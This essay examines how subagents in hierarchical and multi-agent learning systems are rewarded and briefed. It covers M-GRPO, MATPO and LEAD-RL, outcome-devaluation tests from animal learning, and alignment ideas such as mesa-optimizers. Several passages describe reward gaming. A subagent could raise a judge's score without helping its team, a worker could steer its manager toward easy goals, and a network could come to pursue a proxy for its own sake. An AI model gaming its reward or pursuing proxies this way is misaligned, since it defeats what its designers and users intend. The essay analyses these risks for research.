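Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained the main agent and the subagent as separate models, using a method called M-GRPO. A subagent gets no reward if its report is in an invalid format. Otherwise, its reward is

0.1 + 0.4 × (final answer correct) + 0.5 × (quality of the subtask)

In M-GRPO, another language model scores the quality of the worker's report. If that score runs from 0 to 1, an excellent report earns a reward of 0.6 when the team's final answer is wrong, while a worthless report earns 0.5 when the answer is right. The standard FeUdal Network also combines task and subtask rewards. Its formula gives the task reward a weight of 1, and on that scale M-GRPO's subtask weight would be 1.25.

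Hong and colleagues call the balance between rewarding the final answer and rewarding the subtask "crucial". With too much weight on the final answer, a subagent that did well would often lose reward because of mistakes elsewhere. With too much weight on the subtask, it could learn to raise the judge's score in ways that don't help the team. The paper gives no results for other weights, though.

The researchers compared training both agents, training only the main agent, and using a single agent. Training both worked best on all three benchmarks, which test web research and general assistance. The results are plotted as curves, without exact figures. Training the subagent seems to have helped, but the results don't show which part of its reward was responsible. The researchers didn't test a blind version, in which the subagent's reward would give no weight to the final answer.

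Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, went further and gave the subagents no reward for the subtask itself. Their method, MATPO, trains one model to play both roles. The system makes several attempts at each question and scores each attempt by

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation

MATPO mostly rewards a correct final answer, with a tenth of the weight on correctly formatted tool calls. Leaving format aside, suppose two of four attempts succeed. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts score 1 and the failed ones score −1. MATPO copies this score to every subagent that took part in the attempt.

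A subagent that follows useless instructions perfectly therefore scores −1 if the attempt fails, while one that returns nonsense scores 1 if the main agent gets the answer right anyway. Reward hiding was meant to prevent this. The signal can still train subagents over many attempts, because good reports make correct answers more likely.

MATPO answered 42.60% of questions correctly on GAIA-text, 33.00% on WebWalkerQA and 63.64% on FRAMES. A single agent trained in a similar way scored 32.16%, 30.14% and 56.22%. As with Kimi K2.5, the comparison shows the benefit of the whole team design, not of the subagents' reward.

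Some systems reverse Moonshot's arrangement by freezing the main model and training the subagent. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes QAgent, whose search subagent gets a reward of 1 if a frozen model answers correctly using the documents the subagent found, and 0 otherwise. This makes credit easier to assign, because the frozen model doesn't change while the subagent learns.

### Rewarding useful reports

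Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, compared several ways of training the same team. In their own method, LEAD-RL, a judge labels each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful. The label determines whether the subagent receives the team's score. With the scores of 1 and −1 from the earlier example, and before a further scaling step, the subagent gets:

| Report | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
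|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

A helpful report isn't penalized when the team fails, but it isn't rewarded either, because reward still comes only from the final answer.

This differs from reward hiding because the judge assesses whether the subagent's report helps to answer the original question, not merely whether the subagent completed its brief. The judge sees both that question and the correct answer. A subagent that follows a useless brief well would probably get a neutral label and so lose reward if the team failed, whereas under reward hiding it would get full reward.

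Wu and colleagues tested each version on BrowseComp. The last column gives the average number of steps on the critical path, which counts the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Main agent only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
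| Both, with shared score | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Sharing the team's score with every subagent made helpful reports less common, which fits Moonshot's concern about credit. LEAD-RL did better, but it was only one percentage point more accurate than the starting model. Wu and colleagues report no spread across repeated training runs. LEAD-RL also trained for longer, with 60 recorded updates against 34 for the shared score, although they chose every checkpoint using the same validation questions. The report labels come from the same rubric that LEAD-RL used in training, so they aren't independent evidence of quality.

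Both LEAD-RL and M-GRPO assess a subagent's own work as well as the team's result. That may be why training the subagents helped in both cases, while the shared score alone did little for Wu and colleagues. But the studies used different models and tests, and MATPO did well without assessing subagents' own work.

### Purpose in words and purpose in the reward

HIRO's worker observes the target's coordinates in navigation tasks, but its reward does not train it to use them. A language model, however, has already learned from vast amounts of text how a stated purpose affects the way a request should be carried out. If the brief explains what a subtask is for, this can change what the subagent does even if no reward in the team's training depends on the explanation.

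A subagent can therefore be connected to the wider task through its instructions, its reward, both or neither:

| System | Reward during team training | What the subagent's prompt contains | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | None, because it is frozen | Whatever the main agent writes | *Kimi K2.5* |
| M-GRPO | Final answer and judged quality of the subtask | Brief and optional context | Hong and colleagues |
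| MATPO | Final answer, with a small part for format | Brief and the user's original question | Mo and colleagues |
| LEAD-RL | Final answer, depending on how useful the report was | Brief with an objective, relevant evidence and open constraints | Wu and colleagues |

Kimi K2.5's main agent can explain the purpose of a subtask to a frozen subagent, but it doesn't always do so. In one published example, a user asked for a web page about 24 hours of video game footage. The main agent told a subagent to cut a ten-second clip, specifying the source file, the times, the output folder and the form of the command. The brief as printed doesn't mention the web page, apart from a hint in the folder's name. In its reasoning, the subagent referred to the main agent as "the user", so it apparently treated the brief as a complete request. Leaving out the purpose did no harm, because the brief left almost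 nothing for the subagent to decide.

LEAD-RL gives an example of the opposite case, where the reward depends on a question the subagent hasn't seen. The question asked for the total number of extras (runs not scored off the bat) in an unnamed cricket match from the 1980s. The clues included an unusual dismissal, three players out without scoring and three run-outs. The main agent picked five possible matches and gave each subagent one match and the same checklist of facts to find, but not the original question. The subagents' reports ruled out four matches, and the main agent found the answer, 34, from the fifth. During training, subagents like these are rewarded based on whether the team answers the question correctly.

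Pretraining also weakens Dayan and Hinton's main argument for reward hiding, that it lets an unskilled worker learn before its manager is any good. A language model can already search the web and write a report when team training begins, which is why Moonshot could freeze its subagents. The researchers are mostly trying to make the instructions and reports more useful, rather than teaching subagents to follow instructions from scratch.

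General knowledge can also help a subagent notice that a subtask makes no sense, but it may not act on this. Mo and colleagues give an example from a partly trained version of MATPO. The user's question involved the fifth set of US federal rules in alphabetical order, which is the Federal Rules of Evidence. A subagent wrongly reported that it was the bankruptcy rules. The main agent noticed that the order looked wrong, but still asked which part of the bankruptcy rules had the most titles containing "witnesses".

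The subagent offered Rule 9014, "Contested Matters". It reported that no other rule had the word in its title and that this one at least mentioned witnesses in its text. HIRO's worker could never give such a clue that its subgoal was misguided. But the subagent still presented the rule as the answer, and the team's final answer was wrong. Mo and colleagues suspect that the main agent accepted the reports too readily because they arrived as user messages.

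### Does explaining the purpose help?

None of these studies varied only whether the brief explained the subtask's purpose. MATPO came closest by training a version without the user's original question in the subagent's prompt. It reports that including the question led to a "substantial performance gain" on GAIA-text, but shows the gain only as a curve. Judging by the legend, the text also seems to refer to the wrong curve.

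The version without the question also differed in that it could see search results from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and might reveal test answers. If anything, this should have helped it, so it probably doesn't explain the lower score. A bigger problem is that the original question contains facts as well as a purpose. If the main agent leaves a date or a name out of the brief, the subagent can find it in the question. The higher score with the question could come entirely from such details.

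The same uncertainty affects an example from Hong and colleagues. A user researching pets that became invasive after their owners released them asked where a US government agency had recorded the fish from *Finding Nemo* as a non-native species before 2020. Before training, the main agent's brief did not mention the release by pet owners. The subagent returned general information about the fish, and the team gave the wrong postal code. After training, the brief included the detail and the team answered correctly. Hong and colleagues blame the first brief for the error, but training had also changed the models, and the added detail gave the subagent a search term as well as a purpose.

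Passing on the user's original question may also protect against mistakes in the brief. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined how main agents rewrite requests about books. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 specified the work's medium in up to 98% of its briefs for books published before its knowledge cutoff. For books published after the cutoff, only 4–6% of the information it added about the medium was correct. A subagent that sees only the brief can't distinguish the user's request from the main agent's additions.

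Some systems pass on other background instead. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent's command for delegating a subtask requires an instruction and has an optional field for context from earlier attempts. It has no dedicated field for the reason behind the subtask, although the main agent could include that reason in the instruction.

*Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) removed the parts of a system that keep track of the goal. The system's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro programming tasks then fell from 66.7% to 58.8%. The reported counts imply a difference of only four tasks out of 51. The change also affected the whole system, not just what subagents were told.

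There is more evidence of duplicated work, but it mostly concerns missing information about what other agents have done. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) classified the problems coding agents had when delegating work. Failures to pass on or preserve context accounted for 75 cases (9.3%). These included new attempts that repeated earlier work, but also badly organised handovers and main agents that declared a job finished without checking it. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes how parallel subagents can spend so long rediscovering what the main agent already found that the team takes longer than a single agent.

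Explaining the purpose wouldn't necessarily prevent duplicate searches, because two subagents with the same explanation might both start with the same obvious search. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) says that the agents in its system avoid duplicate searches because they can see what the others are working on.

Purpose should matter more for deciding when to stop. HIRO's worker has a clear end point, its subgoal, but a subagent researching a topic can always search for more, and how much is enough depends on what the report is for. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* relays Anthropic's experience that agents sometimes continue after they have sufficient results. Without detailed task descriptions, they can also "duplicate work, leave gaps, or fail to find necessary information". The article gives no figures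 for how often this happens or for how much detailed descriptions help.

Changing the reward produced the measured reduction in unnecessary work. The critical path was 24.5% shorter with LEAD-RL than with the shared score, although neither method rewarded speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the main agent had less to check and fewer searches to repeat because the reports were more reliable, but they did not measure this directly.

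## Does a blind worker value its subgoal for its own sake?

A blind worker pursues its current subgoal much as a person pursues something they want for its own sake, because nothing in the worker's training depends on what the subgoal is for. But when the manager sets a different subgoal, the worker pursues that one just as readily.

A thing has instrumental value for someone who wants it only for what it leads to, and final (or terminal) value for someone who wants it for itself. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of someone who pockets their car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate. The radio then reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The keys now have no use, so the person takes them out of their pocket and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

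Yudkowsky also describes this with expected utility. An agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility. It scores an action by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a sick sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. She has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. If new evidence cut her chance with penicillin to 10%, giving it would score 0.1 and the agent would withhold it. The utilities would not have changed, but penicillin would have lost its instrumental value, which came entirely from the probabilities.

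### Means and ends inside the worker

Suppose HIRO's manager sends the ant to (4, 0) because an apple is there. The worker's Q-values include only goal rewards, so they stay the same if the apple disappears.

The worker values some states only as means. Being at (1, 0) is valuable only because it is closer to (4, 0). If a wall went up between the two, further training would lower the value of going through (1, 0). But the value the worker places on reaching (4, 0) doesn't depend on what it leads to, even though for the manager it is a means to the apple. This is the argument for saying that the worker holds its subgoal as a final value.

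### The subgoal is an input

HIRO's worker pursues a subgoal only while the manager supplies it, whereas a person who wants their sister to live keeps wanting that even if someone names a different patient. The worker receives the subgoal as a list of numbers along with the state, so if the manager changes those numbers, the same weights move the ant somewhere else from the next step on. In the Seaquest experiment, different fixed goals likewise sent the same trained worker to different parts of the sea. If the goals in FeUdal Networks add up to zero, the worker acts at random, so its weights contain no default goal.

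Training teaches the worker a rule for turning any supplied subgoal into movement, along with extra skill at the subgoals the manager sets most often. This rule can fairly be called "obedience", but that doesn't imply that the worker seeks out subgoals or tries to keep them. HIRO's worker learns its Q-values as if the current subgoal were permanent, so it has no incentive to influence the manager's next subgoal.

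*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* leaves more room for this, because the worker's return includes rewards for goals the manager has not yet set. With a discount factor of 0.95, a goal reward ten steps away still counts for about 60% of an immediate one. A worker could therefore learn to steer towards situations where the manager tends to set easy goals. The worker would then value goal reward rather than any particular subgoal, though the DeepMind team does not report seeing this behaviour.

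If the manager and worker count as one agent, the subgoal is still instrumental. The manager values it for the task reward it leads to and can replace it when another looks better. On this view, the worker only carries out the subgoal and doesn't need information about the task reward.

The one-agent view fits less well when the manager and workers are separate agents that act at the same time, as in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit discusses systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, and argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of them. Without one, whether the subgoal is a means or an end depends on where an observer draws the boundary of the agent.

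### A test from animal learning

A rat trained to press a lever for food might press it because it wants the food, or out of habit. Psychologists distinguish the two with a test called outcome devaluation. They make the food worthless to the rat, for example by pairing it with poison or letting the rat eat its fill, and then see whether the rat presses less. If it does, they call its behaviour goal-directed.

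The lever delivers no food during the test. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) explain in *Hierarchical Action Control* that if the rat received the devalued food, it could learn from the bad result, and even a well-practised habit would quickly change.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a finding by Adams, since replicated many times, that devaluation affects an animal's behaviour after moderate training but not after extensive training. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a version of the test in which mice had 45 minutes to fill up on either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour.

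Continued pressing doesn't prove that the animal has a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that it may be confused or forgetful. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a poorly executed devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits.

*Predictive representations* (2024) describes how researchers translated these ideas into reinforcement learning. They modelled habits as model-free control, which relies on stored action values, and goal-directed behaviour as model-based control, which predicts an action's outcome and uses that outcome's current value.

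To run the test on a feudal agent, researchers could train it to send an ant east to an apple. They would then let it learn, without making the trip, that apples have become worthless, and see where it goes next. The designs described so far suggest these predictions:

| Part of the agent | Before any feedback from the trip | After repeated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blind worker with the same subgoal | Goes east | Goes east |
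| Manager that learns from experience | Sets the old subgoal | Gradually switches to another |
| Manager that plans with an accurate model | Sets a different subgoal | Keeps to the new choice |

The middle row matches how *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* describes habits, which change only gradually as people repeatedly experience the new outcome. The bottom row fits the human study by Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, whose title gives its main finding.

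The first column does not distinguish a blind worker from one that has also learned from the task reward, because any worker that acts on stored values will keep going east until it learns otherwise. The two differ only once they get feedback. The standard FeUdal Networks worker would miss out on task reward and could learn to respond to the same subgoal by going somewhere else. A blind worker would still earn full goal reward for every trip, so it would keep going east, which makes it more rigid in this respect than a rat with a habit.

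However, a second devaluation suggests that "final value" may be too strong a term. Suppose the designer stopped giving goal reward for reaching the place in the east. HIRO's worker acts on what it has already learned, so it would keep going there until it relearned. By the psychologists' standard, it is not goal-directed even towards its own subgoal. It has something more like a large set of habits, and the subgoal selects which one to use.

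### Habits with a manager

Some animal habits may also belong to a hierarchy. Balleine and Dezfouli propose that practice joins actions into sequences, such as pressing a lever and then going to the food tray, and that a goal-directed process chooses between whole sequences. Devaluing an outcome partway through a sequence doesn't affect this choice, so the animal carries on, but it can stop choosing the sequence if an experimenter devalues the outcome of the whole sequence.

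Dezfouli and Balleine tested this account in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (2013) with a task in which people made two choices in a row. The first choice usually led to one slot machine but occasionally to another, and the second was which arm to pull. When people repeated a first choice after a reward, they also tended to pull the same arm as before, even if they were now at the other machine. Their reaction times were under 379 milliseconds when they did this and over 437 when they switched arms. This suggests that they had chosen both actions together at the start.

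The parallel with feudal agents is close but not exact. A practised sequence runs without any check on the result of each action, while HIRO's worker observes the ant's state at every step and can correct its course. HIRO's manager also receives all the task reward from a goal period, so a penalty partway through lowers the manager's total even though the worker gets no signal of it.

### Has anyone run the test on a feudal agent?

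No one seems to have published a devaluation test on a feudal agent. Dayan and Hinton came closest when they moved the goal in their maze, but the system kept learning while they measured how quickly it recovered. They wrote that it "slowly" learned not to search the old place, which fits a manager that learns from experience. *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022) also moved a reward, for agents that could commit to repeating an action for several steps. These agents had no manager, and they too could relearn after the move.

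In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed a test for other agents, based on the animal experiments. A map has two end points, T1 with a reward of 4 and T2 with a reward of 2, so a trained agent goes to T1 from almost anywhere. The researchers then cut the reward at T1 to 1. At first they start the agent only near T1, in an area it can't leave, so it can discover the change but gets no practice at going to T2. They then start it in the middle of the map to see which way it goes.

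In a small grid world, an agent that learned a model and planned thoroughly with it went to T2 straight away. Q-learning needed more training, and its total shortfall was equivalent to failing every trial for about 39,500 steps. Van Seijen and colleagues say the test works for any reinforcement learning algorithm, though *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) says "almost all". Researchers should therefore be able to run it on a feudal agent.

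A planning manager might fail this test. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known systems with learned models, adapted poorly to this kind of change. This matters for feudal agents because Director builds on DreamerV2.

Wan and colleagues traced some failures to details of how the agents planned. In a simple grid world, one agent updated only the value of the square it was on, so what it learned about T1 did not change its values for other squares. Another used a model that predicted two steps ahead, but the predictions were based on how the agent had behaved before the change. Both agents ended up mostly moving back and forth and collecting nothing. An agent without a model did better because it kept going to T1 and collecting the remaining reward of 1.

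A manager has to look ahead over a whole goal period, so it is particularly at risk from predictions that assume the worker's old behaviour. A blind worker should reduce this risk because its response to a given subgoal does not depend on the task reward. If the reward changed, the manager's predictions of where each subgoal leads would still be correct, and it would only have to update its estimates of the reward there. If the worker also learned from the task reward, its behaviour could change too, which would make those predictions out of date.

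### What the alignment literature adds

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also ask when a trained network has a goal of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an "optimizer" if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training algorithms are optimizers in this sense. If training produces a network that also runs such a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the base objective used in training.

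The base optimizer is the learning algorithm that trains the worker, with goal reward as its base objective. The manager only supplies the subgoal, so it is not the base optimizer, and working under it does not make the worker a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues warn that "mesa-optimizer" does not mean a subsystem or subagent. In their view, a table that stores the right output for each input separately can never be one, which rules out Dayan and Hinton's workers. HIRO's worker is a neural network, so it could in principle run a search, but nothing in its training requires this.

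*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) questions whether a worker rewarded for reaching its subgoal therefore wants to reach it, or wants reward. In Turner's account, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and this alone doesn't determine what the trained agent aims for. For example, if the goal is the only red object in every training maze, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the goal.

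Varied subgoals should make this problem less serious for a blind worker. A worker that has to reach hundreds of different places can't succeed by always heading for red objects. But if the manager nearly always sends it to doors, a worker that always heads for doors will earn almost as much reward as one that follows its subgoal.

Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. The worker in FeUdal Networks uses one of these methods, but Dayan and Hinton used Q-learning, which isn't one. Turner also argues that theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy don't apply to real-world agents, because they can't try everything. That reason is weaker for a worker in a small maze, which can try almost everything.

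*Lost Purposes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes something very similar to feudal reinforcement learning in human organisations. People rarely lose track of plans they made themselves, so nobody driving to the supermarket for chocolate keeps opening and closing the car door once the chocolate is gone. But an organisation may pay someone for every car door they open, because that is easy to measure, and this person has no reason to care whether the driver reaches the supermarket. Neither *Lost Purposes* nor Turner's essay mentions feudal reinforcement learning, and alignment writing that discusses it directly seems to be scarce.

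Reward hiding puts a similar incentive scheme inside one program. The main difference is that a feudal manager learns from the task reward and can stop setting open doors as a subgoal. The organisations Yudkowsky describes often have nobody in that position. In one example, a Soviet shoe factory beat its quota by making lots of tiny shoes. The officials above it didn't check closely because they also wanted to report beating their own quotas.

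*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) argues that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. The standard worker in FeUdal Networks has such a mixed reward, while a blind worker earns reward only for the means.

### Can blindness model how means become ends?

Hubinger and colleagues explain how a single network might come to pursue a means for its own sake. Suppose the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, which lights it ten seconds later. If training rewards only the lamp, a network that aims to press the button will behave exactly like one that aims to light the lamp. A devaluation test could distinguish the two networks by cutting the wire between the button and the lamp.

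They also suggest why training might favour the button. A network that pursues a convenient proxy doesn't have to keep working out what leads to the real objective. They compare this with evolution, which gave humans a direct dislike of pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

The best argument for using blind workers as a model is that they save effort in the same way, and that a goal can move from the input into the weights without any retraining. Suppose one unit in the worker's first layer calculates

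0.5 × position + 2 × subgoal + 0.1

If the manager always sends 4 as the subgoal, this equals 0.5 × position + 8.1. An engineer could remove the manager and the subgoal input, add 8 to this unit's constant, and adjust the other units in the same way. The resulting network would behave exactly as the worker did, with the goal fixed in its weights. On this view, the subgoal was a means only because the manager could change it.

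Blind workers are also convenient for experiments because researchers know the means and the end, and can choose when to break the link between them. They could then measure how much task reward the agent loses by continuing to pursue the means. In an ordinary trained network, it may be hard to tell what the goal is.

The best argument against saying that a blind worker values its subgoal for its own sake is that its designers reward it for reaching subgoals from the start, so a means doesn't turn into an end during training. In the lamp example, training rewards the end, and the puzzle is how a network could come to aim for the means anyway. Hubinger and colleagues call this an inner alignment problem, a mismatch between the base objective and the network's own objective. A blind worker that reaches a useless subgoal has done what its base objective rewards, but that objective doesn't match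 what the designers want, which is an outer alignment problem.

This objection is convincing about how means become ends, but less convincing about how a system behaves once it pursues a means for its own sake. Blind workers could show that behavior, though not how likely ordinary training is to produce such a system. Even in the network with 8.1 in its weights, the fixed goal came from an engineer's edit rather than from training on the task.
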